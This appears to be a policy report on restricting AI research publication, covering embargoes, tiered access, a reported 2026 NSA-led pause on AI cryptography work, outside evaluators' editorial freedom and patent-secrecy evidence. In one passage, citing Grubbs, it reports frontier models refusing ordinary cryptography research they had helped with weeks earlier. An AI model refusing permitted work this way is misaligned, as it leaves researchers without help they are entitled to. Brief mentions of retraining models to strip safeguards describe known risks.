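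If m is 12, a six-month embargo gains 4.7 months, whether it is imposed for commercial reasons or for safety. But DeepMind can use the method in the meantime, and a paper that makes Gemini look bad may contain nothing relevant to capabilities. The chief executive of Iris.ai, a Norwegian startup that makes AI tools for science, told The Next Web that she found it hard to imagine DeepMind releasing something like AlphaFold, its protein-structure system, as readily under the new rules. That is speculation, since the reported embargo covers generative AI, but a broad definition of "strategic" could have this effect.

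Meta also tightened its rules in 2025 by adding another review before its FAIR research laboratory could publish, Huang and Weinberg reported in *A Meta Change on Publishing Research Causes a Stir*. A spokesperson replied that Meta had "not prevented researchers from publishing", according to Heise's *FAIR*.

Leading companies usually set no date for releasing the details of their largest models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose training code, dataset sizes or training duration for several of their most resource-intensive systems. A compulsory six-month embargo on training recipes would therefore barely affect these companies unless it also required them to release the recipes afterward.

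### Setting the terms

A fixed term is simple, and authors can plan around it. The best argument for allowing renewals is that nobody knows in advance how long a method will take to be rediscovered. Suppose the average is 3 months for half of the embargoed methods and 36 months for the rest. After six months, 86 percent of the methods that nobody has rediscovered are from the 36-month group. Renewing the embargo on all the remaining methods for another six months adds an average delay of 5.1 months, compared with 4.1 for the first term.

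This works only if the office running the embargo can tell which methods other groups have found. It will see published rediscoveries but not secret ones. If inspectors already review the training code on monitored clusters, they could report when an embargoed method turns up there. Otherwise, the office should be wary of treating a lack of known rediscoveries as evidence that a method is hard to find.

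The rules should also specify that an embargo ends immediately if someone else publishes the same method or it leaks to the public, since the embargo would then restrict only the people who obeyed it. The embargo should also end if regulators finish their preparations ahead of schedule.

The decision is harder when one rival is already using a training method in secret. In computer security, an attack in progress shortens the deadline for disclosure because users urgently need protection. But publishing the training method would help regulators and safety researchers only a little, and it would give the method to every other project. The embargo should probably continue, but regulators should start preparing immediately.

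Authors need a way to prove that they were first. They can compute a cryptographic hash of the finished paper, a short string of characters that is in practice unique to that text, and have the office publish it with the date. The hash doesn't reveal the contents, but once the paper is out, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the text hasn't changed. This is simpler than storing an encrypted copy, and it still works if the office loses its files.

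A date stamp doesn't replace a publication, however. Shevlane explains in *The Artefacts of Intelligence* that conference papers are central to AI researchers' careers, and that job advertisements often ask for papers at particular conferences. A doctoral student who graduates during an embargo could miss out on a job. The office could let the conference review the paper in confidence and then certify that it was accepted, though several more people would then know the method.

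Project Zero needs to tell only the maker, which can fix the flaw. A training method has no such fix, so researchers should tell people who can prepare for it, mainly the officials who set the cap and the inspectors who enforce it. They should not tell rival developers. *On closed door AI safety research* suggests that an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, could help laboratories share unpublished safety research privately. Sharing capability-relevant methods the same way would spread them to the companies best equipped to use them.

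### How a temporary embargo becomes permanent

Crootof points out that researchers can release a result later but can't take it back once it is published. This is a good reason to pause before publishing, but it is an equally good reason to renew the embargo each time it expires. The official deciding whether to renew loses nothing from further delay, but may be blamed if the embargo ends and something goes wrong.

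Even a small bias toward renewal can greatly lengthen an embargo. If officials renew a six-month embargo nine times out of ten, it lasts five years on average (6/(1 − 0.9) = 60 months). If m, the mean time to rediscovery, is 12 months and rediscoverers keep quiet, that embargo delays others' access to the method by only 10.4 months on average. An embargo can also outlast its original purpose, as the secrecy order on the radar-absorbing tile did.

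Companies also have a commercial motive to exaggerate dangers, which Crootof calls the pretext problem. She proposes that researchers say what a system can do and why they are withholding the rest, so that others can judge whether the reason is credible. Employees could also challenge weak excuses, unless their contracts prevent them from speaking. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that DeepMind employees in London are frustrated by legally binding limits on what they can say. An embargo rule should therefore guarantee authors the right to complain to an outside body.

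The most important safeguard is to make publication the default. At the start of the embargo, the authors would deposit the finished paper with a journal or library, which would publish it on the due date unless it received a written renewal. This would prevent an overworked office from extending an embargo by failing to answer. Depositing the paper early also ensures that the team writes up its work before moving on. The archive would tempt thieves, so the authors should encrypt the paper and give the key to a different institution.

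Renewing an embargo should require new evidence, such as a delay in lowering the cap, and a decision by people who didn't impose the original embargo. A reasonable limit would be one six-month renewal. If m is 12, the first six-month term gains 4.7 months, the second adds 2.9, and a third would add only 1.7. If m is 3, even the second adds less than half a month.

A public register would let outsiders check that embargoes end on time. Since July 2025, Project Zero has publicly announced each flaw within about a week of reporting it to the maker, giving the maker's name, the product, the date of the report and the deadline (Willis, 2025). For a training method, even a description of the subject could give others a clue to the method, so the register should list only the organization, the hash, the starting date and the release date.

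## Giving different readers different access

Tiered access lets some people have all or part of a result immediately, whereas an embargo makes every reader wait until the same date. The journals that held the bird flu papers in 2012 were open to such an arrangement, but officials couldn't set one up in time. AI methods pose a further problem because authors can keep control of some parts of a result after sharing them but lose control of others completely.

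### What authors can release separately

Take the imagined optimizer that is supposed to train language models twice as fast. Its authors have six things they could release:

- The claim that such an optimizer exists.
- The evidence, such as training curves and comparisons with AdamW.
- The method, meaning the rule for each adjustment and the reasoning behind it.
- The code that runs the method efficiently on many chips.
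- The text on which the authors trained their test models.
- The trained models.

People can use code, data and models without getting a copy. A researcher can send questions to a model on the authors' computers, or send a program to run on their data and receive only the totals. The authors can withdraw this access later. A host can also notice somebody copying a large model, since one with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. An optimizer's update rule would fit on an index card, so a visitor could memorize it without the host noticing.

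Releasing one part can give away another. Code contains the method, a detailed training curve can show when the learning rate dropped, and even a claim without details reveals to rivals that a solution exists. Before any part is released, somebody should therefore try to reconstruct the withheld parts from it.

Withholding evidence is awkward because other scientists have little reason to believe a claim they can't check. An independent laboratory could repeat the experiments confidentially and publish only whether the speedup was real. This check would be useful even without restrictions on publication, since Wen and colleagues measured much smaller speedups than the inventors of several optimizers had claimed.

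### Structured access

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) makes the main argument for letting people use AI without giving them a copy. Shevlane thought the debate about publication norms focused too much on which information to withhold. A model is both a file that people can copy and a tool, and a developer can offer the tool without sharing the file. His early example was OpenAI's GPT-3, which approved users could reach only through a web page or by connecting their own software to OpenAI's service.

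Shevlane argues that selective disclosure works badly for technologies with both good and bad uses, because there is "no sweet spot" at which people know enough for only the good uses. Microsoft researchers released a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the last piece of code it needed to produce text, because its answers were often offensive. The chatbot was unusable without that code, but fully usable by anyone who found a substitute online. Developers also can't take information back after sharing it, or be sure that the recipients won't pass it on.

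A hosted service gives the developer much more control. A company that doesn't want people to use its model for medical diagnosis could remove medical text from the training data or turn away customers who want diagnoses. It can also monitor use, shut out people who break the rules, and withdraw an ability that later proves dangerous. These controls are much weaker if users have their own copy, which they can retrain to remove the safeguards.

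This works well for trained models, which are Shevlane's subject, but an idea is different because someone who has read the optimizer's update rule can use it on any computer, forever. Giving the rule to some readers and not others is selective disclosure, with all the weaknesses he describes.

He mentions that the same principles could cover the software and hardware used for training, and this could help other sciences. For example, a trusted host could run the secret optimizer as a service. Epidemiologists would send in their model and data, and the host would train the model and return it. The host could limit the computation in each job and refuse to train language models. It should return only the finished parameters, because a user with the data and a snapshot from every step might be able to work out the update rule.

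The epidemiologists would be able to use the fast optimizer without learning how it works. But this access wouldn't help a statistician who wants to know why the optimizer converges, and a hospital might not be allowed to send its patient records to the host. Anyone who wanted to reproduce the epidemiologists' work would also need to use the same host.

Tiered access can protect trained models, large datasets, and the code and logs behind a frontier-scale recipe. It works poorly for a short idea like the transformer, and for decentralized training, which is designed to run on machines that no single host controls. Of the two imagined papers that seemed worth restricting, the training report suits tiered access, while the decentralized method would have to be withheld or delayed.

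### Three tiers for a training report

A workable system for the training report could look like this:

| | Public | Vetted researchers | Named institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they get | The claim, summary evidence, safety test results and any theorems | Detailed evidence, and hosted use of the model, code and data | The full recipe |
| Who qualifies | Everyone | People with a specific project | The office that sets the training cap, inspectors, and a few safety laboratories |
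| Vetting | None | Identity, project and conflicts of interest | Security inspection and a list of named readers |
| Logging | None | Every job and every file taken out | Every time someone opens a document |
| Time limit | None | Length of the project, up to a year, renewable | Six months, renewable until the recipe is public |
| Appeal | Anyone can ask for a withheld part to become public | Written reasons for refusal, then an outside panel within a month | The same panel, with security clearance if necessary |

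People in the middle tier should be able to use the code but not read it, because there are too many of them to keep a secret. Under Wasil and colleagues' assumption about leaks, a group of 200 readers would have a 63 percent chance of leaking the recipe, compared with about 10 percent for a group of 20.

When the office misses its deadline, applicants should get access automatically only if the office can undo a mistake. A researcher whose application goes unanswered for two weeks should get hosted access, which the office can still withdraw. An institution that wants to read the recipe should have to wait for a decision, because the office can't undo that disclosure.

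Logs also create a risk for researchers. They show what somebody is investigating months before publication, and the developer may be a competitor or the target of the investigation. An outside custodian should therefore keep the logs and tell the developer only about violations.

After time-limited access ends, readers still remember what they read. Someone who reads the full recipe at a safety laboratory in March may work for a rival developer in June. The top tier should therefore stay small, and it needs confidentiality agreements that outlast the access.

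### The encryption discoveries of 2026

In December 2026 the public learned that an improvised system of tiers involving the mathematics of encryption had operated for months. Web traffic, bank transactions and private messages mostly depend on RSA or on elliptic curve cryptography, a newer system that does the same job with shorter keys. Both use calculations that are easy in one direction and seem extremely hard to reverse. People trust them mainly because decades of attempts to break them have failed.

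*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that in the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google began telling the US government that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on this mathematics. The companies had not broken encryption, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration asked them to pause the work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it.

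VandeHei couldn't establish whether all the companies had paused. But two anonymous sources told Reuters that all three had done so at the NSA's request, according to *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Geo News. The sources said Google's cryptography research had effectively stopped in November, and one said Anthropic's had been on hold since October. According to the cryptographer Paul Grubbs in *Un cri de cœur chiffré* (2026), the *Financial Times* reported that the NSA wanted further work confined to small teams cooperating with the agency.

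The public warnings were confusing. On November 30, Anthropic disclosed a theoretical attack on post-quantum cryptography, the newer standards meant to withstand quantum computers. Independent cryptographers considered the attack impractical. On December 2, the NSA told organizations to move to post-quantum cryptography immediately, citing private disclosures from AI companies.

Eight companies backed the NSA's call the same day: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. *Tech giants issue urgent AI encryption warning* (Sabin and Olson, 2026) reported that they did so after private briefings on the discoveries. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, confirmed that his company had been "briefed on something". When pressed on which systems to worry about, he named RSA and elliptic curves.

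But the NSA and two other government offices also said that day there was no "immediate and widespread threat". According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), even cybersecurity experts struggled to tell how serious the danger was, and the price of bitcoin plunged.

On December 5 Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had promptly reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They said the discoveries were no immediate threat to the public, did not affect the US post-quantum standards, and were unrelated to the attack Anthropic had disclosed that Monday.

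The companies did not say which systems were affected, and they withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. Both planned to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027, several years earlier than previously planned.

At that point, the companies' researchers had the methods, the government had a report, and the other companies in the joint warning had a briefing, though it is not known how detailed it was. Everyone else knew that a weakness existed and what to replace. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide "who sees what when".

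The NSA may want to make its part in this permanent. Sources told Reuters that the agency was considering requiring people to show it any significant findings from AI-backed code-breaking first, Geo News reported. It was also considering security clearances for sensitive work and limits on what commercial AI users could do to find weaknesses. Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements, how widely they would apply, or who would enforce them. The NSA's earlier review of cryptography papers was voluntary, so requiring a first look would go considerably further.

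The agency replied on December 8 that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports", and described its work with the companies as a defense against foreign spies who were targeting their models, research and people (Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). But it did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their cryptography research (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*). The NSA did not immediately answer a request for further comment (The Straits Times, 2026, *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms*).

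### Would adversaries find the same weaknesses?

The main objection to the restrictions is that they bind only Americans. Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that foreign AI companies would freely do the research Americans could not, and that nobody can "maintain a monopoly over math". The joint statement itself cites a similar argument from the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who called for more research in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026). Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argues in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (2026) that limits on finding weaknesses could leave American consumers, businesses and the government more exposed.

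The discoveries support this objection, since two companies found weaknesses separately. The time between the two discoveries would help estimate how soon a third group might succeed, but the companies are not publishing the dates. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, while some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones.

Still, the objection is much stronger against pausing research than against withholding methods. A pause stops defenders from finding the next weakness, while withholding the method of an attack only has to work until people have replaced the vulnerable systems. Suppose outsiders would take a year on average to find the weaknesses, with the same chance of success each month. The chance that none had found them by the end of June 2027, when Anthropic and OpenAI plan to have moved their systems, would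 be about 56 percent (e^(−7/12)), or about 10 percent if the average were three months. Most organizations will probably take longer to move than these two, and moving doesn't protect messages that an attacker has already recorded.

A withheld training method would face the same problem of rediscovery and the same risk of theft. According to *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026), the *Financial Times* found that Anthropic and OpenAI remain vulnerable to state hackers. If so, the secrets are least safe from foreign governments at the companies that hold all of them. The public warning may also have encouraged other groups to look for the weaknesses, just as a product that hints at its training method can encourage others to look for that method.

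But the encryption case was easier in several ways. Organizations could act on the claim alone, because they can replace RSA without knowing how anyone might break it. The secrecy can also end once they have replaced it, just as an embargo on a software flaw can end once the flaw is fixed. If an AI developer announced that it could train models at half the usual cost, regulators could lower their cap, but almost nobody else could do anything useful with the news.

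Secret attacks are also easier to verify than secret training speedups. A company that could break RSA could prove it by factoring a large number chosen by a skeptic, who would check the answer by multiplication. To confirm a training speedup, someone trustworthy would have to watch the training run or repeat it.

Cryptographers make systems safer by attacking them, so a long pause in research probably makes encryption less safe. Advocates of a halt to AI development, by contrast, want a pause so that researchers stop finding better training methods.

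The encryption case also shows that whoever runs the top tier may have a conflict of interest. The NSA also breaks codes, so it could exploit a weakness that it saw first. An AI ministry with its own models would have the same conflict over a training method. Secret rules are also hard to appeal against. VandeHei generally approved of the cooperation but compared the NSA's scrutiny of unreleased models to "a secret regulatory regime", under which the administration had rejected or pulled back several models.

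### Access in exchange for silence

Researchers who depend on a company for access may have to accept its conditions on what they publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (October 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could make public. Some of these evaluators would work inside the companies to judge how dangerous the models were, and the companies feared that the evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals.

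Both companies had promised the opposite a few weeks earlier. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed their "editorial independence". *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) gives more of the dates and the companies' replies. According to the two sources, both companies wanted strict control until at least October 5, though by October 8 Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on.

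Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before decided for themselves what to publish, but that it kept the right to review and approve reports by new firms while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports, that it usually removed secret details, and that it let evaluators say when it had made large cuts.

The report describes negotiations and relies largely on anonymous sources. It shows how criticism could be suppressed without anyone openly demanding it, though it doesn't identify any criticism that either company suppressed. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what companies consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with information needed to judge a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions. The companies also choose their evaluators, so an evaluator that publishes something embarrassing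 may worry about its next contract.

However, the fear of leaks is reasonable, and some of the proposed measures are narrow. One would stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Another would have company employees observe the evaluators at work, which would give more protection but could discourage the evaluators from pursuing awkward questions.

Under tiered access, the developer should be able to object only to publishing technical details on a list that it and the researchers agreed on in advance. It could have two weeks to object, after which the researchers could publish. The researchers should always be free to state their conclusions and say how much the developer removed. If the two sides disagree about a detail, the panel that hears access appeals could decide.

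### Sensitive biology

Biologists have more experience with limiting access. Shevlane compares hosted AI to laboratories that make DNA to order and screen requests so that customers can use the service for research without obtaining something dangerous. This control on use works because most biologists order their DNA from a company. Large clusters of chips are a similar point of control in AI.

In October 2025, Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and colleagues published a study in *Science* showing that screening software often missed the DNA for dangerous proteins they had rewritten with AI protein-design tools. They worked with the software's makers on a patch before publishing. The paper was public, but anyone who wanted the sensitive data and code had to apply to IBBIS, a biosecurity nonprofit. Applicants had to give their identity, affiliation and purpose, and experts reviewed the requests.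 IBBIS sorted the material by hazard and could lower the restrictions later.

This is close to the three-tier design, with an independent custodian in place of the developer. It also had two advantages over a training recipe. The software makers could patch at least part of the gap, and the authors could separate the sensitive material, mostly sequences and programs, from the paper's scientific point.

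A February 2026 proposal in *Science* would sort biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels before anyone trains a model on it, and would leave most of it open. The tighter controls would cover new data that could teach a model how a virus's genes affect dangerous traits, such as how easily the virus spreads. AI has no equally clear dividing line, because ordinary text and general mathematics also improve capable models.

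Withholding data also works less well once a model is downloadable. The Arc Institute left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data for Evo 2, an open-weight model of DNA that it released in 2025. Other researchers later restored some of the missing ability by training the model further on viral sequences. Consistent with Shevlane's argument, the institute could have blocked that training by hosting the model instead of releasing its weights, but fewer biologists could then have adapted it for their own work.

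### Who is left out

Tiered access often excludes people who aren't dangerous. Nationality is the bluntest criterion. In April 2025 the US National Institutes of Health barred institutions in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela from its controlled-access data, whatever their project. The security clearances that the NSA is considering could have a similar effect, since the US government normally grants them only to citizens. American AI companies employ foreign experts, and would have to get exemptions for them or give the work to Americans. According to Geo News, one of Reuters' sources said that some foreign cryptographers might even lose access to their own work if the government classified it.

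Limiting the work to small teams at AI companies would also exclude academics, however trustworthy they are. Grubbs reports that frontier models have begun refusing to help his colleagues with ordinary cryptography research, including some tasks the same models would have done weeks earlier. He fears that restrictions like these could eventually stifle independent research in the field. The biggest advantage of structured access is that a provider can withdraw a hosted tool, but this also means a scientist can lose the tool halfway through a project.

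The cost of meeting access conditions can shut out poorer institutions even when no rule excludes them. A university may not be able to pay for hosted computing, a secure room or a lawyer to read the access agreement, while a well-funded company with a worse reason for wanting access can afford all three.

Some remedies are fairly cheap:

- Authors keep access to their own work, whatever tier it ends up in.
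- The office judges the person and the project, and has to justify any refusal based on nationality to the appeal panel.
- A university or scientific society can vouch for researchers who have no large employer.
- The custodian offers free computing up to a fixed amount and provides the secure environment remotely.
- Researchers who lose access partway through get notice and time to finish, unless they have broken the rules.
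- The office publishes the number of applications, refusals and delays by country and type of employer.

These remedies would help most in the middle tier, where admitting another researcher reveals little and the custodian can revoke their access. In the top tier, every additional reader makes a leak more likely. If many scientists in other fields need to read a method itself, tiered access will either exclude most of them or fail to keep the method secret. In that case, a short embargo followed by full publication would be fairer.

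## Measuring the cost to other sciences

All of these options would harm other sciences to some degree. No restriction on AI papers has been in force long enough to measure that harm, so the best evidence comes from older restrictions on patents, dangerous pathogens and laboratory mice. A government that restricts AI papers should start measuring before its rule takes effect, because much of the harm is work that never happens and leaves no record.

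### How the harm reaches other fields

The most direct harm is that researchers in other sciences never learn of a useful method. If a faster optimizer went unpublished, hydrologists who fit flood models with the same kinds of optimizer as AI developers would keep using a slower one. They wouldn't complain, because they wouldn't know the faster one existed.

Researchers may also switch to other topics. A doctoral student in statistics has little reason to choose a thesis topic that might need official permission three years later. If she avoids it, there is no paper to refuse, so the office's figures don't include the loss.

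Papers that the office clears still come out late. Broad screening makes this worse because most of the papers it flags are harmless. Authors can also lose credit for a discovery if a group in another country publishes first during the delay.

Replication is harder when authors have to leave out code or settings. Wen and colleagues could correct inflated speedup claims only because they could run the optimizers themselves. Scientists in other fields depend on such checks because few have the time or expertise to test an optimizer.

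Finally, journals, universities and employers may be stricter than the law requires, because they could be penalized for releasing the wrong paper and gain little from any single one. This happened with dangerous pathogens. *The Impact of Regulations, Safety Considerations and Physical Limitations on Research Progress* describes how US government agencies added their own, stricter security programs to the federal rules.

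### Secret patents

The largest American effort to withhold inventions from publication took place during the Second World War. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, estimates that the Patent Office issued about 11,200 secrecy orders, on roughly one application in 25. They covered radar, cryptography, synthetic rubber and much else. In November 1945 the office lifted almost all the remaining orders at once.

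Gross compared firms' patenting before and after the war, according to the share of their wartime applications that had been secret. His estimates imply that a firm whose applications in a technology area had all been secret was 27 percentage points less likely to patent there in the late 1940s than a similar firm with almost none. The gap was still about 25 points in the late 1950s. For firms with fewer than 20 patents before the war, the gap was initially 67 points. He found no clear effect on firms with wartime research contracts, which had the government as a customer.

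Gross also examined whether secrecy reduced later work by others. He compared secret patents with public ones of the same class and year, and checked whether the difference was larger for early filings, since applications from early in the war stayed secret longest. Among firms without research contracts, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15 percent more likely to receive a later citation than those filed in 1940. The gap came mainly from inventions made three or four years after the original, and then it faded. He concludes that the policy prevented a generation of follow-up inventions but the secret ideas were not permanently forgotten.

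These results have limits. The Patent Office began printing citations only in 1947, so citation data miss most of the war. A firm that stops patenting may still be inventing. The orders also blocked patent rights and sales. For example, Du Pont's catalogs from 1944 and 1946 contained almost none of the new chemical terms from secret patents. These other restrictions make it hard to isolate the effect of missing information. The total effect on invention is unknown, since the most heavily restricted classes grew quickly both before and after the war.

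A newer study, *Do patents enable disclosure?* (de Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri, 2024), covers peacetime secrecy orders on patents filed between 1982 and 2000. Nobody can cite a patent while it is secret, so the study examines the older patents that each secret patent had built on. It compares these with older patents of the same class, year and citation record that had led to a public patent instead. If secrecy interrupts a line of research, fewer new patents should cite the first group than the second.

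De Rassenfosse and colleagues found that when a secrecy order lasted more than three years, the older patents received about 1.35 fewer citations during the secrecy period. They call this a 41 percent reduction, measured against the average for all the patents in the sample. The reduction is about 36 percent when measured against the comparison patents alone, and 29 percent in a statistical model designed for counts. The gap had not closed five years after the secret patents came out.

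They also ran a placebo test on orders shorter than a year. These orders didn't delay publication, because the Patent Office didn't publish applications before granting them and examination took at least that long. The older patents in these cases had no detectable drop in citations, which makes it less likely that secret patents belonged to declining lines of research.

Citations from defense contractors fell by about 27 percent of their average, and citations from everyone else by about 70 percent. This suggests that the main cause of the drop wasn't defense firms keeping their own inventions out of the patent system. It is also a bad sign for other sciences, because outsiders seem to lose the most, perhaps because insiders hear about secret work in other ways. But the main result is based on only 297 secret patents, and matching can't rule out every hidden difference.

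### Earlier publication

The best evidence on delay comes from the American Inventors Protection Act, which shortened it for US patent applications. Before 2000, the patent office kept applications secret until it granted them, which took about three and a half years on average. The act required the office to publish most new applications 18 months after filing. Twenty-six Nobel laureates had opposed this change, arguing that it would harm inventors and stifle new inventions.

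*Patent Publication and Innovation* (Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu, 2022) compared 316,563 US applications with their European "twins", applications for the same inventions at the European Patent Office. The European office had always published applications after 18 months, so the twins show how citations would have changed without the new law. Relative to the twins, the US patents gained 14.7 percent more citations over ten years, and their first few citations arrived at least a quarter sooner.

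After the law, near-duplicate inventions became less similar, while more distantly related ones became more similar. Applicants also abandoned fewer applications. Earlier publication therefore seems to have stopped some rivals from repeating each other's work and helped people in neighboring areas use it. Of these studies, this one comes closest to measuring a benefit across fields.

Companies whose patents had been the slowest to appear also raised their research spending, by 4 percent for each additional 16 months or so that publication was sped up. That result is weaker because it compares different companies instead of two versions of the same invention.

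The effect on citations may be an underestimate, since anyone could already read the European twin. The effect was indeed larger for inventions whose twin was a Japanese application, published in Japanese. However, inventors who sought no foreign patents could opt out of early publication, and the law let the others claim royalties for use of their inventions before the patent was granted. Researchers who publish AI papers would usually have no such protection.

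In the final version of the study, Hegde and colleagues estimate the average acceleration at about a year and a half. If citations fell in proportion to the length of the delay, a six-month embargo would reduce them by about 5 percent.

### Vetting the researchers

Some proposals would license researchers or give access only to vetted people. The US did this in biology after the 2001 anthrax attacks, when two laws tightened control over who could work with dangerous pathogens and how. *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act* (Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2010) compared papers on anthrax and Ebola from before and after the laws, using *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium the new rules didn't cover, as a control.

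By the simplest measures the field did well, with more papers, more authors and more organizations working together. But authors also joined and left the field at a higher rate, which did not happen in *Klebsiella* research, and each paper cost two to five times as much research money. Elizabeth Casman, who led the study, told Bob Grant for *Biosecurity laws hobble research* that a million dollars had paid for an average of 17 anthrax papers before 2002 and only 3 afterward.

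The laws probably don't explain all of that drop. Funding grew enormously after the attacks, and papers appear years after the grants that pay for them, so output per dollar would have fallen for a while anyway. Still, the researchers' accounts make it plausible that the laws had a large effect. Researchers had to record the exact volume of a sample when they moved it between containers in the same laboratory. A virologist at a US Army institute said that new staff needed six to nine months to get into a containment laboratory, but in 1998 she had waited about a month for access to the most secure one.

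Some of the harm was to work that the rules barely covered. Collaboration between American and foreign scientists increased on Ebola, but it shrank in the part of anthrax research that didn't involve live, virulent bacteria. Perhaps foreign partners avoided anthrax research altogether because checking which projects the law covered was too much trouble. The Army virologist also said that other countries had copied the American rules and become reluctant to share samples. Her laboratory had waited nine months for a virus that had killed an American soldier.

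So for AI, a rising number of papers doesn't show that a licensing rule is harmless. The office should also record what each paper costs, how long new researchers wait, and who leaves the field.

### Opening access to mice

Academic geneticists experienced the reverse of tiered access in the late 1990s, when two expensive techniques for engineering mice became almost free to use. DuPont controlled the patents on both techniques, Cre-lox and Onco. According to the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016), academics had needed costly licenses and had to report their progress to DuPont every year. After DuPont reached agreements with the US National Institutes of Health in 1998 and 1999, academics could fill in a one-page form and pay a small fee.

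*Of Mice and Academics*, a working paper by Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2009), tracked citations to the papers that introduced 2,171 types of mice. The agreements covered 130 of these types, and the rest were the comparison group. Annual citations to the papers on the newly accessible mice rose by 30 percent relative to the others. The increase was 22 percent in the first three years and 43 percent after that, so the full benefits of openness took time to appear.

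Most of the gain came from senior authors who had never cited a particular mouse before. Citations from these newcomers rose by 38 percent, while the 13 percent rise among previous users could have been due to chance. Later papers also covered a wider range of topics. The final version by Murray and colleagues adds that scientists created no fewer new mice of these types, though they might have created fewer if licensing had been an important incentive.

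Tiered access would therefore probably do the most harm to people who have not yet used a method. An office would naturally ask existing users how well the system works, but they have already done the work of getting access. The evidence is good but narrow, because only 28 of the 130 mice were of the Cre-lox type and DuPont was protecting its business, not public safety.

### From patents and mice to preprints

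AI researchers often post a paper within days of finishing it, which makes it hard to apply any of these percentages directly.

| Study | Option it bears on | Why the harm could be larger for AI papers | Why it could be smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross; de Rassenfosse and colleagues | Withholding | A year of secrecy covers many more rounds of follow-up work | The orders also blocked patents and sales, and others may rediscover AI methods sooner |
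| Hegde and colleagues | Embargo | The US patents had twins that were already public in Europe | Researchers also learn about methods from talks, code and products |
| Dias and colleagues | Licensing or vetting researchers | A category of ideas is vaguer than a list of organisms | A mathematical proof needs no guards or sample records |
| Murray and colleagues | Tiered access | Software costs almost nothing to copy, so open access could attract more newcomers | A good host could approve users faster than DuPont did |

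A delay in publication affects some readers more than others. Other AI researchers may build on a paper within weeks, so they could lose several rounds of work to a six-month embargo. An epidemiologist who would have adopted the method three years later may hardly notice the same embargo, but would lose just as much as anyone else if the method stayed secret. This is a reason to prefer short embargoes to withholding if the main aim is to protect other sciences.

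The direction of these effects is more reliable than their size. Long secrecy reduced follow-up work in both wartime and peacetime, and restrictions hurt small firms and newcomers most. But most of the outcomes measured were citations, which show whether people built on a result, not how much good it did.

### What to record before the rule starts

The baseline should cover at least three years and end before the government announces the restriction. If it ends later, it might include papers that authors rushed out before the deadline, which would make the baseline too high and the first months of the rule look worse than they are. A statistics office or a group of universities should collect the data, because the office that runs the restriction would be evaluating its own work.

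| Measure | What to record | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions | New preprints and journal submissions each month, by subject and country | 15 percent fall over a year, relative to the comparison group |
| Citations across fields | Citations from other sciences to new papers on shared methods, within two years | 15 percent fall, relative to the comparison group |
| Time to publication | Days from finished draft to public release, from a regular survey of authors | Median rises by more than two weeks |
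| Topics near the line | Number of papers, and of first-time authors, on subjects just outside the rule | 15 percent fall, relative to subjects further away |
| Replication | Share of papers with usable code, and number of independent repeats | Either falls by a fifth |
| Over-compliance | Papers that journals or employers hold back although the rule doesn't cover them | More than one in a hundred authors report it |

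The thresholds are judgments, but they have some basis. Publishing patents at least a year and a half earlier raised citations by about 15 percent. If neighboring fields lose that much under a rule meant to leave them alone, the rule reaches much further than intended.

Analysts can find topics close to the restricted ones with the kind of text comparison that de Rassenfosse and colleagues used as a check. Software turns each document into a list of numbers, so that documents on similar subjects get similar lists. If authors are avoiding the restriction, papers will become scarcer on topics just outside it but not on more distant ones. Authors might also describe the same work in different words, so somebody should read a sample of the papers.

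The office should also keep a record of the papers it stops. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) recommends recording the subfield and institution of every paper that reviewers reject as too risky, and possibly demographic information about the authors, to check for discrimination. This record would show whether papers from small universities are rejected more often than similar papers from large companies.

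### Choosing a comparison group

AI tools are changing how much scientists publish, so a simple before-and-after comparison could be badly misleading. Suppose new optimization papers received an average of 4.0 citations from other sciences before the rule and 3.8 after it, a fall of 5 percent. Over the same period, papers in a branch of statistics that AI developers rarely use went from 4.0 to 4.4. The estimated effect of the rule is then

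(3.8 / 4.0) / (4.4 / 4.0) − 1 ≈ −14 percent.

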